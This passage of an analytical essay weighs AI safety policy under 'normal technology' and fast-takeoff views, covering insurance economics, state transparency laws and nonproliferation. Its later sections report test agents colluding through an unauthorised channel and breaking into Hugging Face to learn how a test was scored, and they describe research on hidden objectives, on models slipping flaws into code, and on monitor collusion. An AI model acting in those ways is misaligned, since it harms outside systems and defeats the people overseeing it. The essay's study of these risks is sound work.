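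| Purchase | Average wealth, without → with | Risk-averse person's equivalent, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 to cut the chance of loss from 80% to 70% | $28,000 → $32,000 | $15,800 → $12,100 |
| $5,000 to cut the loss from $90,000 to $80,000 | $28,000 → $31,000 | $15,800 → $21,700 |
| $1,000 to cut the chance of loss from 2% to 1% | $98,200 → $98,100 | $95,500 → $96,700 |

The first purchase is self-protection. It would raise the risk-averse person's average wealth, but she turns it down because it would make her worst case worse. The loss would still happen seven times in ten, and she would then have $5,000 left instead of $10,000. The second purchase is self-insurance, which improves the worst case, and both people buy it. In the third row, where the danger is rare, the risk-averse person buys protection that the other person refuses.

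Hofmann's *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving* finds the same pattern when people pay now for protection against a later loss and can also save. More risk-averse people always choose more self-insurance, but they choose more self-protection only if the probability of loss is small enough. So risk aversion gives the most support to prevention when the danger is unlikely. It strengthens the case for prevention more for someone who puts the risk from AI at 1% than for a pessimist who thinks catastrophe is close to certain and has only weak measures to offer.

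The mechanism in the first row applies only to disasters that leave survivors who are poorer for having paid for prevention, such as an economic collapse in a country that has already spent its reserves on it. Extinction leaves no survivors, so the size of the budget depends on how much worse death is than a reduced income, a judgement that Jones's model takes as an input. "Risk-averse" can also describe a funder's attitude to its own impact rather than to outcomes for the world, and the two kinds of caution favour opposite grants. A foundation that dislikes the thought of achieving nothing will prefer bed nets, which almost certainly save someone, to a grant with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe.

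### Weitzman's argument from fat tails

The best attempt to defend the insurance analogy comes from climate economics. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) argues that when nobody can put a limit on the possible damage, the case for action rests more on insuring against catastrophe than on weighing likely costs against likely benefits.

His argument starts from the value of an extra dollar to people who have become poor. On a common assumption about risk aversion, that value rises with the square of the fall in consumption. If consumption drops to a tenth of today's level, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much, and at a hundredth it is worth 10,000 times as much. Whether such cases matter depends on how quickly their probability falls as the losses grow. If the growth of consumption follows a bell curve whose spread is known, that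 probability falls faster than the value of a dollar rises, so the expected value of an extra dollar is finite.

But nobody knows the spread. Researchers have to estimate it from limited observations, few of which are disasters. Averaging over all the spreads that fit the data produces a curve with a fatter tail, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls much more slowly. The value of an extra dollar then rises faster than the probability falls, so the expected benefit of securing one more unit of future consumption is infinite. More data thins the tail, but no finite amount makes the expected benefit finite. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. It assumes that losses have no known limit, that evidence cannot settle the spread, and that the value of an extra dollar keeps rising as consumption approaches zero.

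Weitzman limited the spending that a catastrophe could justify by capping the loss with a number like the value of a statistical life, but for civilisation. Nobody knows how large that number should be. On his assumptions, the largest share of consumption a society would give up to remove a risk of total catastrophe is *pλ/(1 + pλ)*, where *p* is the probability and *λ* is the value per person, in multiples of yearly consumption. He put *λ* at roughly 100 for an ordinary human life and used 1,000 as an example of a higher value. The table applies the formula to his 0.5% risk and to the 0.02% risk estimated by a sceptic who doubts that the fast-takeoff world will arrive.

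| Value per person (*λ*) | Risk of 0.5% | Risk of 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 67% |

A budget that ranges from 2% to 67% of consumption at the same probability is of little use to a finance ministry. Like the figures in Jones's simpler argument, these are prices for removing the entire risk.

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen possible catastrophes comparable to worst-case climate change. In 2009 he thought climate change was much more pressing than any of them, though he admitted that this might be little more than intuition. Part of his argument still applies to AI, because nobody knows how much automated research would speed up progress and there is hardly any data to estimate it from. Weitzman maintained that the more speculative a small probability of disaster is, the less safely it can be ignored. Narayanan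 and Kapoor treat speculative risks in nearly the opposite way.

That claim is too strong for a yes-or-no event. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is either zero or 2%, and cannot tell which, should act as though it were 1%, because the uncertainty doesn't raise the average. Uncertainty does matter when the danger begins at an extreme point on a scale, because not knowing how widely outcomes vary makes extreme outcomes more likely. The takeoff speed that would outrun every safeguard may be such a point. Weitzman's argument is therefore a reason to distrust estimates very close to zero, but a much weaker reason to scale up an estimate that already accounts for uncertainty.

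In the main criticism, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) argued that the theorem rests on two very strong assumptions, that the tail is very fat and that the value of money rises without limit. Under the second assumption, the world would have to spend $10 trillion on deflecting an asteroid even if the probability of a hit began with a million zeros after the decimal point. Societies actually accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them costs too much.

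To test how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger, Nordhaus collected data on the economic output of 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by more than half in 1.1% of country-years, but larger falls became rare too quickly to produce an infinite expected loss at normal levels of risk aversion. This is weak evidence about AI, because a country that collapsed in those years could still trade with its neighbours and receive aid from them, and the sample includes nothing like a disaster that strikes everywhere.

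Another of Nordhaus's objections, that the dismal theorem leaves out policy, is more damaging to the case for an AI safety budget. The theorem measures how bad the worst outcomes are, but not whether anything can be done about them. Nordhaus noted that if no policy could stop the worst asteroids, their size would not affect the best choice of policy. Similarly, a fast takeoff that no affordable research could make safer adds nothing to the value of research, however terrible it would be.

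Weitzman had anticipated the complaint about infinity. He wrote that anyone can remove the infinity by setting a limit on the loss, but the answer then depends on where the limit goes. Weitzman (2011) later said he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to the formal model. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck 2010) shows how much the limit matters by comparing a fat-tailed forecast of warming with a thin-tailed one, both giving a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. In Pindyck's model, warming of about 10°C cuts consumption by 91%. If the value of an extra dollar stops rising at any temperature below that, the thin-tailed forecast justifies more spending. Pindyck concluded that catastrophe insurance can be justified without a fat tail. The catastrophe must be likely enough to matter and the measure must do enough good for its price, so the funder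 still has to calculate expected value.

Pindyck also pointed out that climate change is only one of the catastrophes a society might pay to avoid. If it would pay 10% of GDP to avoid each of twelve catastrophes considered alone, the total would be 120% of GDP, which it couldn't pay. Paying to avoid some of them leaves it poorer, so it can pay less to avoid the rest. Someone who calls AI safety an insurance premium therefore has to say which other premiums, such as those for pandemics or nuclear war, society should cut to pay it.

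### When the protection is dangerous too

Someone who buys fire insurance knows in advance that the most they can lose on the policy is the premium. Protective measures often have no such limit. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein based a well-known objection to the precautionary principle on this fact. In its strong form, the principle requires governments to block an activity until someone has shown it to be safe. Sunstein argued that this rule would forbid every course of action, including the block itself, because there are dangers on all sides. A regulator that holds back a new drug protects patients from side effects, but some patients die whom the drug would have saved. The principle seems to provide guidance only because people look at one danger and overlook the others.

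Weitzman raised the same difficulty with his own argument. He asked, without claiming to know, how to compare the fat tail of climate change with the fat tails of proposed remedies, such as nuclear power or geoengineering, and whether his version of precaution would stop all progress if governments took it literally.

Sunstein supports precaution against catastrophe, provided that governments also count the dangers of the precaution itself. His objection implies that the insurance analogy fits research grants much better than restrictions, because a failed grant usually only wastes money, while a restriction can add to the danger. Describing a restriction as insurance hides the question of whether it reduces the total risk.

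### Hedging with investments

People also apply the financial idea of hedging to AI safety. A hedge is an asset that pays more if the outcome its owner fears happens. For example, an airline that buys oil futures gains on them when fuel becomes expensive, which helps cover its fuel bill, but buying them doesn't affect whether the price of oil rises. Safety work, by contrast, tries to change which outcome happens, and it pays its funder nothing.

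A funder can combine the two through mission hedging, which means investing its endowment in assets that gain value when the funder's cause becomes more urgent. A foundation concerned about fast AI progress might hold shares in AI companies. If progress speeds up, the shares should rise, and the foundation will have more to spend on safety when each dollar is more useful.

A published model of mission hedging, built on data up to early 2022, found that it usually did worse than a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money. The main reason was that the diversified portfolio offers a much higher expected return at the same level of risk, so it would probably do better even if AI progressed faster than expected. Shares also track the progress of an industry poorly. Across 66 industries, the average correlation between revenue and share returns was only 0.21. Mission hedging could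 beat a portfolio of global stocks and bonds under favourable conditions. The shares needed a correlation with AI progress of at least 0.25 if that progress varied by 20% a year, and 0.5 if it varied by 10%. The analysis gives a 70% probability that AI safety donors should not put their next dollar into a hedge, and concedes that its assumptions about how much more useful money becomes if AI progresses faster have no strong justification.

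The estimates date from when AI was a small part of the business of companies such as Google, so the correlation may be higher now. Even if it is, buying shares in AI companies might help them move faster. A hedge is also useful only if its owner has time to spend the winnings, and there might not be time in a takeoff lasting a few months.

### What insurers have done about AI

Some insurers sell policies against harm from AI, while others have sought permission to exclude it. In 2025, underwriters at Lloyd's of London began to offer cover, developed by the start-up Armilla, for companies facing legal claims because a chatbot or similar tool had performed worse than expected. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do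 so. From January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, offered optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover.

Insurers face a far smaller version of the problem that makes extinction uninsurable. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a mistake by one AI supplier that led to thousands of claims at once. Pooling risk fails when many customers rely on the same model, and that can happen in a normal-technology world without superintelligence.

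Insurance could still encourage prevention. Ehrlich and Becker showed that market insurance and self-protection can reinforce each other when an insurer charges careful customers less. An AI company would have a reason to test its systems more thoroughly if doing so lowered its premium. But the insurer has no financial reason to prevent damage above the policy limit, and the company's owners have none to prevent damage above the company's value. Nearly all the harm from a catastrophe would be above both amounts.

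For the same reason, we can infer very little from the insurance market about how likely a fast world is. An insurer may exclude a risk because it is large or because nobody can price it. An insurer that keeps selling AI cover may think catastrophe is unlikely, or may be disregarding extinction because it would have no claims to pay afterwards.

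## Which safety measures are worth having in both worlds?

Some safety measures would be worth buying for someone who knew that AI would turn out to be a normal technology, and also for someone who knew that a fast takeoff was coming. These are no-regret measures, and they have to meet two conditions:

*benefit in a normal world > cost*

*benefit in a fast world > cost*

The benefit is net of any harm the measure does. The cost includes staff, political attention and lost freedom as well as money. Neither condition depends on the probability of a fast world, so people whose estimates of it differ by a factor of fifty can still agree on which measures meet both.

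Requiring a measure to be worth its cost in both worlds is stricter than requiring its expected benefit to exceed its cost. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and would bring benefits worth $100 billion in a fast world but only $0.2 billion in a normal one. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the chance of a fast world is above 0.8%, but it fails the stricter test because it loses $0.8 billion in a normal world. A programme that costs $1 billion and brings benefits worth $1.5 billion in either world passes.

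The name "no-regret" is slightly misleading. A measure passes the test if it is better than doing nothing in each world, but it may still be too weak to prevent a catastrophe, and the money may have a better use. For example, someone who could afford only one of these programmes and chose the second would gain $98.5 billion less in a fast world than if they had chosen the first.

### Four groups of resilience policies

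Narayanan and Kapoor organise their policy advice around resilience, a society's capacity to absorb shocks and limit the damage. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay draws on the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who compared four ways of governing a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution deal with dangers before people use the technology, which is difficult with AI because its risks are hard to identify in advance. Liability makes whoever caused the harm pay for it, but it can be unclear what an AI system caused, and the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful products. Resilience, the fourth approach, means preparing for harm that nobody can predict in detail. It covers accidents, attacks, and shocks that may or may not end in harm, such as the theft of a model's weights.

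| Group | Examples | Narayanan and Kapoor's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the foundations of democracy | A free press, equitable labour markets | No-regret |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research on AI risks, transparency requirements, technical expertise in government, international cooperation | No-regret |
| Specific protections | Early warning systems, defences against known risks, AI tools for defenders, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and researchers | No-regret |
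| Spreading AI and its oversight widely | Competition, open model releases, several regulators instead of one | Helps in a normal world, but may make a superintelligence harder to control |

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing the policies in the last row too, but cautiously, and with more readiness to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

The essay calls the other policies no-regret because they would help whatever happens with AI. But a policy can help and still not be worth its cost, and the essay gives no costs. "Equitable labour markets", for example, could mean a small retraining scheme or an overhaul of the tax system. Still, most of the case for a free press has nothing to do with AI, so concerns about AI only have to justify the extra spending they prompt. Of these policies, people who expect a fast takeoff have most reason to question AI tools for defenders,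 which are useful only while defenders can trust them.

### What both teams endorsed

Six of the eleven points in the joint statement in Asterisk concern policy. The statement came out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where participants from both sides looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none.

Both teams regard alignment as unsolved and want more research on it. They would not give current AI systems autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to evaluate systems during and after training, and whistleblowers and outside researchers to have stronger protection. They also want governments to employ people who can evaluate AI models and follow the industry. They consider the spread of AI through the economy generally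 good, because it brings benefits, teaches people about the technology's weaknesses and can help defenders. Both teams think rapid, secret improvement of AI would be dangerous, so they want information about capabilities, safety incidents and test results to reach the public quickly.

Agreement between rivals makes a law easier to pass, but it doesn't show that the measure works or that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The agreement on critical systems may also be temporary. The AI 2027 team thinks it might eventually make sense to hand important decisions to AI systems rigorously shown to be aligned or adequately controlled, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to remain a large part of human work. The statement also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic explicitly plan to automate their own research, which is hard to reconcile with keeping AI from running technology companies.

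### Audits and transparency duties

In a normal world, disclosure helps customers and regulators check AI companies' claims about their products. In a fast world, a government could use it to detect a takeoff early enough to respond.

Three American states have put parts of this into law. Their laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision,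 or evading control.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Final version signed 27 March 2026, takes effect 1 January 2027 | Signed 6 July 2026, takes effect in stages from 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
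| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 2028 |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | None | Yes, including an anonymous internal channel |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the three laws and concludes that they have become a national standard in practice, because the leading developers operate in all three states. The laws could still change. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a year of federal attempts to override those laws without a statute. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would override only weaker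 state laws and would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement.

California's law is less than a year old, so the best evidence on audits comes from other industries. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) found that these auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers changed the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories, assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central fund and rechecking some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and these factories reduced their pollution.

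Illinois has adopted only some of these safeguards. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids auditors and developers to hold financial interests in each other, as well as payments that depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The audit checks whether a developer has met the law's requirements, including the promises in its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass. The joint statement asks for auditors who evaluate the safety of the AI systems themselves. New York may come closer with a new centre at Binghamton University, which will evaluate advanced systems independently, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

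For a fast world, the main weakness is timing. Developers have to publish a transparency report when they release a model to outsiders, but the systems that matter most in a takeoff may be ones a company uses only for its own research. New York and Illinois partly cover these systems by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. In *AI 2027*, where the takeoff lasts less than a year, a regulator would receive about four summaries, all written by the company it regulates. It would be more useful to require a report as soon as AI systems begin to lead a specified share of a company's research.

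These laws have little downside in a normal world, since they mostly require large companies to write, publish and file documents. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. Some people who are wary of detailed regulation also support transparency rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. But California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that the legislature passed in 2024. Transparency duties therefore pass the test fairly easily, though their effect may be small. In New York and Illinois, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

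### Incident reporting and whistleblower protection

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, relies on news reports and so misses failures that journalists don't cover. Mandatory reporting would fill some of the gaps. For example, if the same fault appeared in several hospitals, a regulator could recognise a pattern where each hospital saw only an isolated mistake. In a fast-takeoff world, an employee may be the only source of news about a dangerous system that a company has not released. In *AI 2027*, the public learns that OpenBrain's most advanced system is misaligned because someone leaks an internal memo.

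Research on corporate fraud suggests that employees notice things official watchdogs don't. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17%, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission. Employees exposed 41% of cases in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. Other differences between industries may explain part of that gap, but it suggests that legal protection works better with a reward attached. However, a share of a $1 million fine is small next to the salary and stock that an employee of a leading AI company might lose.

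The protections also have gaps. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The Illinois bill defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents, which could leave out an engineer on another team who notices something wrong.

The joint statement calls for informing the public of incidents quickly, but the Illinois bill exempts incident reports from public records requests and schedules the first anonymised summary for 2029. California will begin publishing its summaries in 2027, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*. Confidentiality may encourage companies to report more candidly. Yearly summaries are frequent enough to spot trends in a normal-technology world, but a fast takeoff could be over before the next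 summary appears.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test case

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

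Both worldviews can explain this incident, so it does little to settle which is right. On the normal-technology view, it was a failure of security engineering. The agents pursued a high score by a route OpenAI had left open, and familiar remedies apply, such as tighter access limits, better isolation and monitoring that alerts someone promptly. On the fast-takeoff view, it was a small preview of misalignment, because the agents pursued an aim nobody had given them, coordinated without permission and got past the barriers around them. On either view, the incident is a reason for better containment and disclosure.

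It also shows where the reporting laws are weak. Under the Illinois bill, a break-in that injures nobody and causes no catastrophic damage is a "critical safety incident" only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The bill excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue about whether a hacking test is such a test, and about whether the agents deceived OpenAI or simply went unnoticed. The 72-hour deadline begins only when a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, so a company that cannot see what its agents are doing gets more time. The laws would be more useful in both worlds if they also covered any escape from a test environment that reached someone else's systems, even if nobody was hurt.

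### Cyber defence and pandemic defence

Criminals constantly attack hospitals, banks and local governments, so better cyber defence is worth having even without a fast takeoff. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that tools for finding software flaws automatically tend to help defenders more than attackers. A company can run the tools on its own code and fix the flaws before release. The American defence research agency DARPA tested this kind of automation in a competition that ended in August 2025. The finalists' AI systems found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

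Once a software flaw is found, someone still has to install the fix, and a hospital may be running equipment whose manufacturer stopped updating it years ago. Money for cyber defence is therefore likely to do the most good where upgrades are slow. In a fast-takeoff world, cyber defence also makes model weights harder to steal and leaves fewer vulnerable computers for a misaligned system to take over. But attackers would have better tools too, so defenders would gain an advantage only if they fixed flaws before attackers exploited them.

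Pandemic defence easily meets the normal-world condition. Suppose that once a century a pandemic kills 0.3% of Americans, or about a million people, which is roughly the risk that Jones gives for Covid-19. At the regulators' value of $10 million per life, the expected loss is $100 billion a year. Measures that halved the number of deaths would therefore be worth up to $50 billion a year to the United States, even if AI never made a pandemic more likely.

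In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, a fast-takeoff scenario, a misaligned superintelligence kills most of humanity with biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor consider bioweapons a real danger but object to calling them an AI risk. They think restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment would work as well against attackers who use AI as against those who don't. Whether bioweapons count as an AI risk matters little when choosing measures that suit both worlds.

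The most suitable defences work against many diseases, including unknown ones. One example is ultraviolet light near the ceiling. Escombe and colleagues (2009) tested it by piping air from a hospital tuberculosis ward in Lima to groups of guinea pigs. Tuberculosis infected 35% of the animals that breathed untreated air, but only 9.5% of those protected by the lamps. The lamps have to be in place before an outbreak, and a superintelligence that knew about the lamps could choose a disease that doesn't spread through the air, which they would do nothing to stop.

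### Alignment and interpretability research

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that alignment has reduced harmful and biased outputs and helped make language models commercially viable. They deny that it can prevent misuse, because a harmful task can look innocent. A phishing email may be no different from an ordinary one, so email filters and browser warnings protect people better than a model that refuses to write emails. On the fast-takeoff view, alignment is the main defence against systems that people can no longer supervise.

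The joint statement names four kinds of research that both teams support. Research on chain-of-thought monitorability aims to keep a model's intentions readable in the reasoning it writes before answering. Mechanistic interpretability is the search for the computations inside a model that produce its behaviour. Scalable oversight develops ways for people to check work that is too difficult for them to judge directly. The science of generalisation studies how behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations.

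*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) provides some evidence that such methods work. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams, who did not know what it was, to investigate. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the aim. The fourth, which could only converse with the model as a customer would, did not. This result supports interpretability research and giving safety auditors access to a company's models as well as its documents. But the researchers had planted the aim, and the model was less capable than the people investigating it, so the experiment does not show that the same methods would expose a superintelligence trying to hide its aims.

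Alignment projects differ in how well they meet the normal-world condition, so a funder who wants only no-regret projects should judge each proposal separately. A method for detecting when a medical chatbot presents a guess as fact would be useful in any hospital, but companies have a commercial reason to pay for that work. Public money adds more where the results help everyone, such as tools that any auditor can use. Research on supervising systems far more intelligent than people is harder to justify in a normal world, because those systems may not exist for a very long time.

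### Are these measures strong enough for a fast world?

The main objection to this list is that measures chosen because they suit both worlds may be too weak for the more dangerous one. The AI Futures Project expects monitoring and audits to fail once AI is far more capable than its overseers. In its scenario, though, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to muddle through.

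The objection is strongest where defenders rely on AI themselves. A company might use one model to write its software, another copy to check the software for flaws and a third to watch for suspicious behaviour. If the model is misaligned, all three copies may share its aims. The second copy could then approve a flaw that the first had inserted, and the third could ignore it, so the company would be no safer than with a single check. The agents in the Hugging Face incident cooperated in ways their developer had not authorised, though as far as anyone knows they did nothing as deliberate as this.

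One answer is to design defences that do not assume the AI is trustworthy. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *AI Control*. They treated a strong model as though it were trying to slip hidden flaws into code, and used a weaker model they trusted to pick out suspicious code for a limited amount of human checking. The best versions caught far more sabotage than simpler safeguards, without losing much of the strong model's usefulness. The joint statement's advice to treat every system as possibly misaligned is consistent with this approach. During a takeoff, however, the gap in ability between the strong model and the trusted one may widen until the trusted model can no longer recognise sabotage.

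*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, gives another reason to invest in defences. Controlling which AI systems exist and who can use them becomes less practical as more developers learn to build such systems, and it blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. The paper therefore recommends that societies also reduce the harm a given AI capability causes once it has spread. They can help people avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. For an attack on a hospital's computers, that could mean deterring attackers, repairing vulnerable software and keeping backups. The approach also applies to harms other than misuse by people, and one of the paper's main examples is loss of control to AI decision-makers.

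In this kind of adaptation, society identifies a risk, develops a response, puts it into practice, and starts again as AI changes. A takeoff lasting a few months might not leave time for even one full cycle, so the argument is much stronger for a normal world or a ten-year takeoff. But protections that are already installed, such as offline backups and ultraviolet lamps, keep working however quickly AI research moves, at least until an attacker finds a way around them.

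In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a more ambitious case for defence. He argues that societies should speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, including protection against disease, secure software, resilient infrastructure and tools for judging what is true. He also wants these technologies to be decentralised, so that protecting people does not require giving one government or company control over everyone else.

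Buterin applied the argument to the fast-takeoff view in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He objected that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. If AI could transform medicine and industry within a few years, people could also use it to filter air better, detect new diseases faster and make software much more secure. He expected cybersecurity in particular to favour defenders in the long run.

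This is a fair criticism of the scenario, but it assumes that the defenders have AI they can trust. If every advanced system comes from a few companies using similar training methods, the same misalignment could affect many of them. Defences also take time, because factories have to make the filters and workers have to install them, while an attacker needs only one way through. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence that technology spreads slowly counts against Buterin here, since defences have to spread too.

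Buterin did not think defensive technology would always be enough. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested that if superintelligence might be only a few years away, the first step should be to make developers, users and owners of AI liable for the harm it causes. If that proved too weak, he favoured giving the world a way to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years, to gain time to prepare. Building that ability might cost little in a normal world, but using it by mistake would interrupt much of the economy's useful AI work.

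## Where does preparing for one world make the other worse?

Limiting who can obtain powerful AI, or slowing its development, could reduce the danger in one world and increase it in the other. People who expect AI to be a normal technology and people who expect a fast takeoff disagree about these policies for that reason, but both can support audits, incident reports and offline backups for hospitals.

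In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor write that policymakers naturally look for compromise when worldviews conflict, but that compromise is unlikely to work here. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands would let governments watch everyone who has it, which might contain a superintelligence. In a normal world it would mostly make a few companies more powerful, and a flaw in one company's model would affect everyone who depended on it. Publishing a model's weights would, in a normal world, give hospitals, small firms and independent researchers a tool they can inspect and adapt, but nobody could recall the model if it proved uncontrollable.

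A partial restriction can have most of the drawbacks of a full one and few of the benefits. If one country bans open-weight models and another allows them, people in the first country can still download a dangerous model from the second. The ban gives little protection, but it still stops local developers from publishing models that researchers and small firms could have used.

### Nonproliferation and resilience

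Narayanan and Kapoor's examples of nonproliferation include export controls on chips and software, licences to build or distribute powerful AI, and bans on open weights. They doubt that such limits can last. Many organisations have published their code, data and training methods, and a government or a rich company can easily afford even the largest models. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware reduce the cost every year. Criminals can ignore a licensing law, and inspectors will find it harder to watch every data centre where someone could train a dangerous model, so enforcement would have to become harsher to stay as effective.

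They also think even effective limits make society more fragile. In the 2000s, worms spread quickly through Microsoft Windows because so many computers ran the same software, and the same could happen if thousands of products relied on one AI model. A society that trusted in a few guarded models would have paid less attention to other defences, so it would be poorly prepared if someone stole the weights or an alignment method failed. Fewer people would also work on safety, because only the employees of a few companies would have full access to the most advanced models.

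Their most surprising claim is that nonproliferation can help create the uncontrollable system it is meant to prevent. A developer that distrusts its users may let the model decide which requests are dangerous. To improve those decisions, the developer may then give the model private data about the user, such as their search history. Each step gives the AI system information and discretion that people used to keep for themselves.

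The argument that limits such as export controls will eventually fail is much stronger for a normal world than for a fast one. If AI develops over decades, the controls have to last for decades, and they probably won't. In a fast world, keeping advanced chips from a reckless developer for two years might cover the whole dangerous period. A leaky restriction could therefore be decisive in a fast world but nearly useless in a normal one, though it harms competition from the start in both.

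The AI Futures Project disputes the claim that spreading AI widely makes a society more resilient. It asks whether a government tightening sanctions on terrorists after an attack would rather deal with a few large banks or thousands of cryptocurrencies. A few banks are easier to instruct, but they are also easier to attack, and the failure of one does more damage. Concentration therefore helps when a government needs to respond to a shock by giving orders, but makes things worse when the shock is the failure of a big institution. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly have such failures in mind, whereas stopping a takeoff would require a few companies to obey orders quickly.

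### Limits on the leading companies

The AI Futures Project also complains that Narayanan and Kapoor attack a policy hardly anyone wants, which is to ban open models while leaving companies alone. The group does not propose this and believes that few safety groups do, if any. Most attempts at safety regulation have included exemptions to protect open-source projects. The group expects company models to become dangerous long before open ones, so it is content with regulating the companies first.

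It argues that this removes much of the conflict. If governments slow the leading companies, or the United States and China agree to slow down together, superintelligence arrives later and the leaders gain less of an advantage over everyone else. Open-source developers benefit too, because their strongest competitors have to wait.

This is a good reply to the claim that safety policy must favour large companies, but it depends on how governments write the rules. A limit that applies only to the most capable models holds back the leading companies. A licence with high fixed costs protects them, because a company with billions in revenue can afford a compliance department but a university laboratory can't. Any limit also gives power to whoever enforces it. A treaty that let two governments decide who may train advanced AI would weaken the companies and strengthen those governments, which matters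 to people who worry about surveillance and democratic decline. The AI Futures Project would also accept an American and Chinese agreement to keep chips from rogue states, and Narayanan and Kapoor would count that as nonproliferation regardless of what happened to open models.

### Restrictions that people can reasonably reject

Narayanan and Kapoor object to restrictions on principle as well as for their effects. They hold that a state must justify limits on people's freedom to those people, and that it cannot do so with beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They doubt that anyone could quantify a violation of this principle for a cost-benefit analysis, so they prefer policies that people with very different values can accept.

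The AI Futures Project complains that rules against discrimination by AI would fail the same test. A possible reply is that many countries already ban discrimination in hiring, so applying the ban to software adds no new premise. That reply covers an employer whose software demonstrably rejects qualified women, but not a rule against a whole class of software based on a forecast that it will make society less equal. Applied consistently, the principle would allow some of the policies each side wants and forbid others.

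The principle also covers only one group's objections. A developer can reasonably reject a licence that rests on a theory about superintelligence, but someone who finds that theory plausible can just as reasonably object to the developer exposing her to the danger without her consent. States routinely restrict people who endanger their neighbours, even when the neighbours disagree about the size of the risk. The argument does support designing restrictions so that their justification needs as few contested premises as possible. For example, a rule against AI agents breaking into other people's computers can be justified without any premise about superintelligence.

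### Open-weight models

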